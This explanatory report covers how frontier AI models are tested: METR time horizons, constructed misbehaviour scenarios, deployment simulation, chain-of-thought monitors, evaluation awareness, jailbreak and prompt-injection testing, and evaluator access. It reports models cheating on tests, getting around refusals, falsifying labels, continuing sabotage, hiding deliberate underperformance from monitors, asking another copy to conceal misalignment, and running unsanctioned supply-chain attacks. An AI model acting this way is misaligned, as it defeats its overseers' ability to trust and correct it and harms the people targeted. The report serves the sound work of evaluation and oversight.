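A result of zero is more easily misread, because a model can fail every run in a test and still be able to do the task. Suppose a model would succeed in 26% of attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.74 to the power of ten, or about 5%. So after ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The table shows how slowly this upper limit falls as testers add runs, and what it would mean for an attacker who can try ten times.

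| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

A modest success rate can also understate the danger when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, an attacker with ten independent tries has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Real tries are seldom fully independent, because the same obstacle may stop all ten, or a defender may notice the first and block the rest. But 97% is still a better guide than 30% to the danger from an attacker who can choose among many weak targets.

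These calculations apply only to the conditions of the test. A model that fails 300 times with a budget of 2.5 million tokens might succeed with 100 million, or with a better scaffold. A developer that writes "we found no evidence that the model can do this" has not ruled out the danger. Ruling it out requires many runs, strong elicitation, and tasks that are clearly easier than the real harm, so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail at the harm too.

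In the past, testers could rule out some dangerous capabilities because models failed easy tasks. If a model cannot solve a beginner's hacking exercise, testers don't need to simulate a company's network to conclude that the model can't take one over. This reasoning no longer works once models pass the easy tasks.

### AI research: the time horizon

In AI research, the fear is that models will help build their successors faster than people can check the results. There is no clear sign of when that happens, so testers measure how much of the work a model can do alone. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon.

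METR first establishes how long skilled people need for each task in its collection, most of which involve software. The blog emptysqua.re, which reviewed METR's original paper, explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. This is a kind of average in which one very slow person counts for less. METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, the method behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve can be written as:

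$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the time horizon. *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, both sides of the equation equal 1 and the chance of success is 50%, which is why METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. If *b* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

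The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails many 12-hour tasks, so a company that needs reliable work would look at the much shorter 80% horizon.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

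A more practical problem is finding tasks hard enough for the strongest models, since METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves to estimate the model's horizon. To prepare for stronger models, METR enlarged its collection in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit.

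When models fail so few tasks, choices in the analysis affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

METR published a larger revision on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The rapid growth continued on work with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth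 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

With the longer tasks, METR can again find some that models fail, but it relies more on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Faisal notes that most of the human times are now estimates. An error in them would cause an error in the horizon, which is measured in human time. Paying several experts to spend a week each on one task would be more accurate but far more expensive.

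Models did less well on the new judgement tasks. METR asked them to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

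OpenAI's own records suggest a similar gap. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The agents still failed at most tasks of these lengths, so they were far from a week-long horizon on real work. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

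Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extended from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's human times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Real assignments can also be ambiguous or impossible, which Naam tried to adjust for in OpenAI's figures.

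Calling the chart "wrong" is too harsh, because it was built to compare models on the same well-defined tasks and still does that. But Naam is right that it should not be read as showing how long a job a company can hand over to a model. For a threshold about the speed of AI research, records of real work are more direct evidence of the feared harm, and only the developer has them.

### When models outgrow the tests

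AISI's shorter hacking tasks are also no longer hard enough to measure how capable some models are. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, called their time horizon, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but AISI could not determine by how much. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

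A perfect score shows that a model can do at least what the tasks require, but not how much more it can do. The developer also can no longer argue that the model must be safe because it fails simple tasks. Harder tests can partly restore that argument, and AISI is building networks with active defences for this purpose. But harder tests take time to build, and models may improve enough in the meantime to solve those too.

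To judge what a model can do, developers have to weigh several kinds of incomplete evidence, such as expert opinion, staff surveys and records of internal use. This can give a better answer than a single benchmark, which covers only part of the possible harm. But it also gives a company more room to reach the answer that suits it, and outsiders can't check a judgement as easily as they can rerun a benchmark.

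Anthropic set its threshold for AI research at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, a range that extends both below and above the company's threshold.

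## Testing how a model behaves and whether its safeguards hold

One successful break-in proves that a model can break into a system, but a hundred well-behaved runs prove much less about how it will behave in the next one, because behavior depends on the situation. A model that follows its instructions in a short, simple exercise may ignore them late in a long task after repeated failures. Testers therefore need situations that resemble real use, and they have to guess which of these will lead to bad behavior.

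The most serious misbehaviour is also rare. OpenAI counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 of Astra's simulated coding tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 tasks would have a 94% chance of seeing none, and would need to run about 4,800 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A million such tasks a day would produce about 630 cases.

Testers have to provoke bad conduct to study it systematically, but they sometimes come across it while measuring something else. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR did not consider the model's time-horizon result robust. AISI caught Sol attempting to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that, on one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

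### Constructed scenarios and automated auditors

In a constructed scenario, testers set up a situation that encourages misbehaviour and count how often the model misbehaves. One of OpenAI's scenarios uses Auto-review, a second model that blocks risky commands in the company's coding tool. Each run starts just after Auto-review has refused a request. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. In a similar test, the obstacle was a warning from the surrounding software, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

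OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training had ended, so the model could not have been trained on them. Astra scored 0% on one and 19% on the other, even though the two tests presented fairly similar temptations. A reader who saw only one score would get the wrong idea of how the model treats restrictions.

Testers can learn more by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. In Apollo Research's simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. When Apollo explained in its prompts what harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly caused the drop.

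UK AISI begins some test runs with sabotage of a safety research project already under way and checks whether the model continues it, because models rarely start such sabotage on their own. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Sol continued in about 1% of cases, usually without telling the user. These figures help to compare models, but they don't predict how often a model would start sabotage on its own. AISI found no confirmed case of Sol or Astra starting it.

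Testers can write only a limited number of scenarios themselves, so they use other models for part of the work. An automated auditor can play the user, simulate the software that the tested model is using, and grade the result. This makes thousands of varied runs practical, but it also introduces errors. The simulated software may contain mistakes that a strong model notices, and the auditor can overlook the same things as the model it audits.

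Automated auditors are most useful if they can find problems nobody has described to them. OpenAI searched Sol's simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none, which is reassuring only to the extent that the search works. The company has begun to test this with an evaluation containing six tasks. In each, a model must rediscover bad behaviour or faulty training environments from real OpenAI research without being told what to look for.

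### Deployment simulation

A constructed scenario can't show how often its situation arises in practice. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI addressed this with deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow such use of their data, removed the last reply from each, and had Sol write a new one. An automated grader then labelled the new replies, and OpenAI used the labels to forecast, for instance, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 Sol replies would break its harassment policy.

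OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 had done. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct such as deception. With an error of 1.5, the actual rate behind a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 could be anywhere from about 7 to 15, and half of the categories had errors larger than the median.

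Coding work is harder to replay because the model's commands change files and other systems. OpenAI uses another model to simulate those systems, with a copy of the original workspace. To test how realistic the replays are, a judge model compares each one with the original run and selects one of the two as real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would select the replay half the time. It selected Sol's replays in 42% of comparisons and Astra's in 42.6%, so the simulation is good but detectable.

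The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. That agreement is the best evidence for the method so far. OpenAI called the absolute rates low. thezvi otherwise welcomed the move towards production traffic but disagreed on this point, because Sol seriously circumvented restrictions in about one of every 400 coding tasks and users increasingly leave such work unsupervised. That rate does seem high for an action that could delete someone's data.

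In its own simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with Sol's 73. If the two models were equally prone to such misbehaviour, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Astra also received milder flags on fewer tasks, 13.62% compared with Sol's 19.46%, although it searched for passwords and keys more often.

Each replay changes only the final turn. An older model or the original run supplied the earlier steps, so the simulation will mostly miss behavior that develops gradually over many steps. The conversations also reflect what people asked of older models, and people may give a more capable model different tasks. OpenAI treats the coding results mainly as evidence about internal use, since its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

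### What the chain of thought can and cannot reveal

Deliberate sabotage and an honest mistake can look identical if testers see only a model's actions, so they also read its chain of thought for signs of intent. OpenAI's graders relied on the chain of thought to identify misconduct in the coding simulations. thezvi objects that a developer who counts misconduct only when the reasoning appears to show bad intent will miss other cases, and may end up with models that hide their intentions, sometimes even from themselves.

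Astra's results strengthen this objection. OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning by asking it to follow an arbitrary rule as it reasons, such as writing only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra also needs written reasoning less. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

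OpenAI then told each model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. This also weakens capability tests, because a chain of thought with no sign of deliberate errors is no longer good evidence that a low score is genuine.

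Astra hid its underperformance only when instructed to, and OpenAI found no sign that it can hide long, necessary reasoning in innocent-looking text. Monitors that also see the model's actions are much better at catching conspicuous harm. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the planted target in its hacking test, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch this way because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it is deliberate.

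OpenAI says these results show the importance of auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. One option is to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Testers can train a small classifier on this activity, using examples of, say, deceptive and honest answers, and then look for the same pattern in new runs. They can also suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

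This kind of evidence does not depend on what the model writes. But a classifier may have learned something that only tends to accompany deception. Testers also need access to the model's internals and a new classifier for each model, because the patterns differ. OpenAI already uses such classifiers as a safeguard on Sol, where they pause an answer that may be turning harmful until a second check is done. Using them to judge a model's motives is more ambitious, and for Astra, OpenAI listed this among the alternatives it was still investigating.

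### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens a good result because the model may be behaving well for the test. If a model recognises a share *a* of the test runs, the rate of misconduct that testers see is:

$$m_{\text{seen}} = (1-a)\,m_{\text{unaware}} + a\,m_{\text{aware}}$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 2% of other runs. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see misconduct in 1% of test runs. If it recognises 95%, they will see it in 0.1%, although customers would still see it in close to 2% of runs. A later model could therefore appear ten times safer only because it recognises more tests.

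Testers usually measure awareness by having another model search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. The system cards for Sol and Astra contain these figures:

| Tests | Model | Share of samples with expressed awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for the GPT-5.6 card | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 43% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| Apollo's tests for the Astra card | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
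| | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting |
| AISI's sabotage tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2%, or 9% with sabotage already under way |
| OpenAI's simulation of coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored 43% in one set of Apollo's tests and 27.7% in the other, so the figures depend heavily on the test, the checkpoint and the settings, and are best compared within a single set. They also cover only awareness that a model puts into words. Apollo cautioned that Sol's low rate could mean that the model noticed less or that it wrote less of what it noticed.

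Recognising a test does not always help a model pass it. In one of Apollo's assessments of deliberate underperformance, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. OpenAI therefore separates general reasoning about grading or monitoring from what it calls oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. In the planted-flag test, for example, Astra's reasoning often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol's reasoning also covered the planted target itself, which is more damaging to the test. The distinction is sensible, but a grader still has to infer from the written reasoning why the model acted as it did.

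Testers can exclude runs in which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI did this in the coding simulation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all runs. Expressed awareness of testing is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out awareness that the models didn't express.

More realistic tests are a better remedy, and the table suggests that replaying real work helps. Even so, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of that gap may be because several models produced the original traffic. Developers can also keep monitoring models after release, as OpenAI does for all of Astra's work with tools. This lets them observe real use without having to imitate it, but any harm at that stage is real.

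### AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. UK AISI built its simulation of such attacks after models had carried them out against real open-source projects and after it had dealt with a related incident of its own. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol, with its misuse filters disabled, took the other two.

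The simulation safely recreated the conditions for this kind of conduct by giving the model a hard exercise and internet access that appeared accidental. Other language models simulated all the responses, so nothing the tested model did reached a real system. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity.

On 28 September, UK AISI announced that Astra conducted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure of 60 in 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may be based on different instructions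 or different definitions of an attack.

OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but AISI's test ranked Sol above Astra. Ability probably explains some of the difference, because a model needs skill as well as willingness to complete an attack. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. Astra was also more careful than its predecessors in one respect, since it often asked for permission before attacking and they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even after recognising that the reply was probably automated.

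Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation could distort this result in the opposite direction from usual, by making it more willing to attack. AISI was running further experiments to test this. Even so, a model that attacks targets it believes are simulated could attack real ones by mistake. AISI noted that in past incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking.

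Past incidents gave AISI a good idea of what to test. AISI warned that testers must also spot failures that no earlier model has shown, which it called "an urgent and open technical question", as quoted by Help Net Security.

### Attacking the safeguards

In a safeguard test, the tester plays an attacker who tries to get past the model's refusals, its filters, and the checks that restrict or ban suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's testing on deliberately difficult examples, Sol's filters caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

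The filters missed almost a fifth of the cyber cases, but they have several chances to stop a serious attack because it takes many steps. If they had an independent 80.6% chance of stopping each step, a five-step attack would get past them about 0.03% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, because a method that gets one step past the filters will probably work for the others. Testers therefore concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

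OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested whether a jailbreak would be useful to an attacker by measuring how many tasks Sol could solve on CyberGym, a set of hacking problems. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best one, so the jailbreak did not make it noticeably less capable. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI made repairs, it succeeded on none, though this result covers only that one known attack.

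Expert attackers kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Four private teams tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they reported before it launched the model. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those too, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. The time experts need to find the next jailbreak is therefore more informative than the number a developer has fixed. It is still only a rough guide to how long real attackers would need, because these testers could see how the filters classified each attempt, which real attackers cannot.

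Developers can also offer bounties, which pay members of the public for each serious flaw they report. Bounties reach people with skills and ideas that the hired teams lack. An unclaimed bounty doesn't prove that the safeguards are strong, because the reward may have been too small to attract capable attackers.

Gray Swan tested Astra against repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a given scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol.

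A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests and be useless, so testers also count false refusals. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of harmless requests, and Sol only about 1%. But Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous requests, up from 3.9%. Astra cut unsafe answers to 0.2% while refusing about 2% of harmless requests, which looks like a real improvement and not just a stricter setting.

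These refusal scores describe the model without its filters. Customers use a whole product, which can be safer than the model alone or add its own weaknesses. When AISI tested Astra through the connection that customers use, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, which would have left few summaries for anyone relying on them to monitor the model.

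OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute CAISI found a more direct weakness in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The institute discovered two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model, and about half of its attempts gave it control of the computer systems the agent could reach. Testing either the model or the software alone would have missed the full attack. CAISI had early access to learn how the product was built, but it tested its attacks on the version OpenAI had already released.

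## Testing by outside organisations before release

An outside organisation can test an unreleased model only on terms that the developer accepts, and those terms limit what it can conclude. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how the company arranges this work and includes extracts from its contracts.

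Outsiders usually design and run their own tests, but OpenAI also asks them to review its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could get by doing the same. Few outsiders could run training on that scale, so OpenAI gave them its method and results to criticise over several weeks, and changed the procedure in response. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only version and score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert.

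### From the contract to the published report

An engagement begins with a non-disclosure agreement. According to the contract extracts, evaluators may publish research based on their work if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals no confidential information and OpenAI has approved the publication in writing. Confidential information includes every output of a model that is not yet publicly available, and anything the evaluator discovers by using that model.

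Whether a version of a model counts as public depends on the planned publication date. A launch candidate will often be public by then, but a helpful-only version probably never will be, so OpenAI could keep control over findings about the model's underlying ability. Under another extract, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, newer models will have replaced the one in the report. The contract terms are also confidential, so readers usually can't check what an evaluator agreed to.

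The developer then gives evaluators access, normally to a model running on its own servers. By default, OpenAI offers versions intended for the public, and it provides more sensitive ones when the test requires them. For GPT-5, it also shared some of its own results and, where needed, kept no record of the evaluators' data, which helps keep test questions private.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less to test a model can usually find only obvious problems. They can run existing tests, but they lack time to build new ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.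 A long window can delay release, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so the version that evaluators studied may no longer resemble the one it releases.

Evaluators often report privately to the developer before they publish. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before launch. A warning at that stage can still affect the release, but the public doesn't see it.

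The developer also reviews what the evaluator plans to publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. These rules are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's contract extracts, which require the company's approval before publication. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, so SecureBio may have negotiated different terms, and SecureBio did publish an unfavourable result from the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a dispute, though, a signed contract would presumably carry more weight than an evaluator's own policy.

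Finally, the developer puts a summary in its system card, and some evaluators publish their own reports. METR's report on GPT-5 is dated 7 August 2025, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared on the day of that model's limited release. Readers therefore learned METR's assessments only after OpenAI had decided to release the models.

Evaluators may also withhold biology results that could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes sorting these results by whether they should be public, shared only with trusted experts or kept private. Results would be shared more widely only when there was high confidence that this was safe. The proposal is sensible, but the Forum's members are the developers whose results would be sorted. SecureBio applies its own list of hazardous topics or consults academics,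 civil society and governments.

### What different degrees of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets testers examine and alter the model's internal activity. The table uses an adapted version of this classification.

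| Access | What testers can conclude | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product gives harmful help with its protections on | The model's underlying ability, or any danger in time to affect the release |
| Helpful-only version with filters off | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether a low score seems to come from a refusal, a broken task or deliberate underperformance | Intentions that the model does not write down |
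| Answers about training and internal tests | Whether the results fit the developer's own evidence, if the answers are true | Whether the answers are true |
| Fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word | A firmer upper limit on ability, and better estimates of rare outputs | Most of what happens inside the model |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that ordinary tests miss | How the company will use the model, or what its successor will be able to do |

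The first three rows all count as black-box access, so that label can describe very different tests.

Grey-box access helps testers estimate how often a model produces rare outputs. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate the chance of a short answer directly. This is harder when the model reasons at length before answering, because many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's design.

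Developers can give outside testers white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. The testers can connect remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's offices.

Evaluators' access to information also varies. A developer might answer only yes-or-no questions about its internal tests, or it might hand over its full reports and transcripts. An evaluator who has the transcripts can check whether a model failed because the developer tested it badly.

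Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of model access and information: black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access with substantial information for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for models that represent a step change. By that standard, Astra probably called for the highest level, because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra, but its access was still black-box.

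Advocates of deeper access acknowledge that it brings security risks and takes up developers' staff time, but argue that the benefits might outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies already accept outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence, because a company's willingness to offer a few days of black-box access doesn't show that white-box access would be worthwhile for it. The stronger argument is that researchers using methods that draw on a model's internals have found dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour that tests of its answers missed.

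### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought for an evaluation published on 26 June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier assessment of risks at the company.

METR began to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same simple scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that the prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how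 often a model cheats.

METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. When a model cheats, testers don't find out whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it couldn't, and may understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and produced an estimate far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The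 top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

How cheating was counted had mattered much less for earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, counting cheating as success raised METR's estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.4, it roughly doubled the estimate, from about 6 hours to 13, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For Sol, it raised the estimate by a factor of more than 23. More cheating explains only part of this growing effect, because any choice in the analysis matters more when a model fails few tasks.

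METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, and full automation is demanding enough that METR could judge whether Sol was capable of it without a precise time horizon. But the evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been, because the scores came from the developer and a long-term trend does not reliably show whether a particular model has departed from it.

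METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities because it thinks that, for current models, limited capabilities do more than alignment to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control. It still found, partly from incidents that OpenAI had shared, that the model openly cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by this, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these problems, it would probably also catch more worrying ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since punishing a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide its intentions.

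By the same reasoning, a better-behaved successor might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* suggests that Apollo's finding complicates METR's reassurance, since Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did and may have noticed the tests without saying so. Catching obvious cheating does not show that monitors would catch careful deception.

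Astra came close to the case METR had warned about. It received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but its chain of thought was also less reliable for detecting deliberate underperformance. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material, not approve conclusions about risk. It also says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or its tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on information that had become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation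 as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers should be able to share technical details without those details spreading, and that evaluators can learn from trial arrangements before anyone adds formal oversight. This is a fair defence of the post, which states its limits unusually clearly. The defence is weaker if relations between METR and OpenAI deteriorate. If OpenAI blocked a conclusion, the same agreement might prevent METR from telling readers what was missing.

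### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 produced a usable time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. An automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, but indicated that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" to check for other ways its results might mislead. The answers increased METR's confidence in the results.

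METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later and published a summary of OpenAI's assertions. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. It also said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Without that last assurance, METR could have measured a much weaker version of the system than the one OpenAI had.

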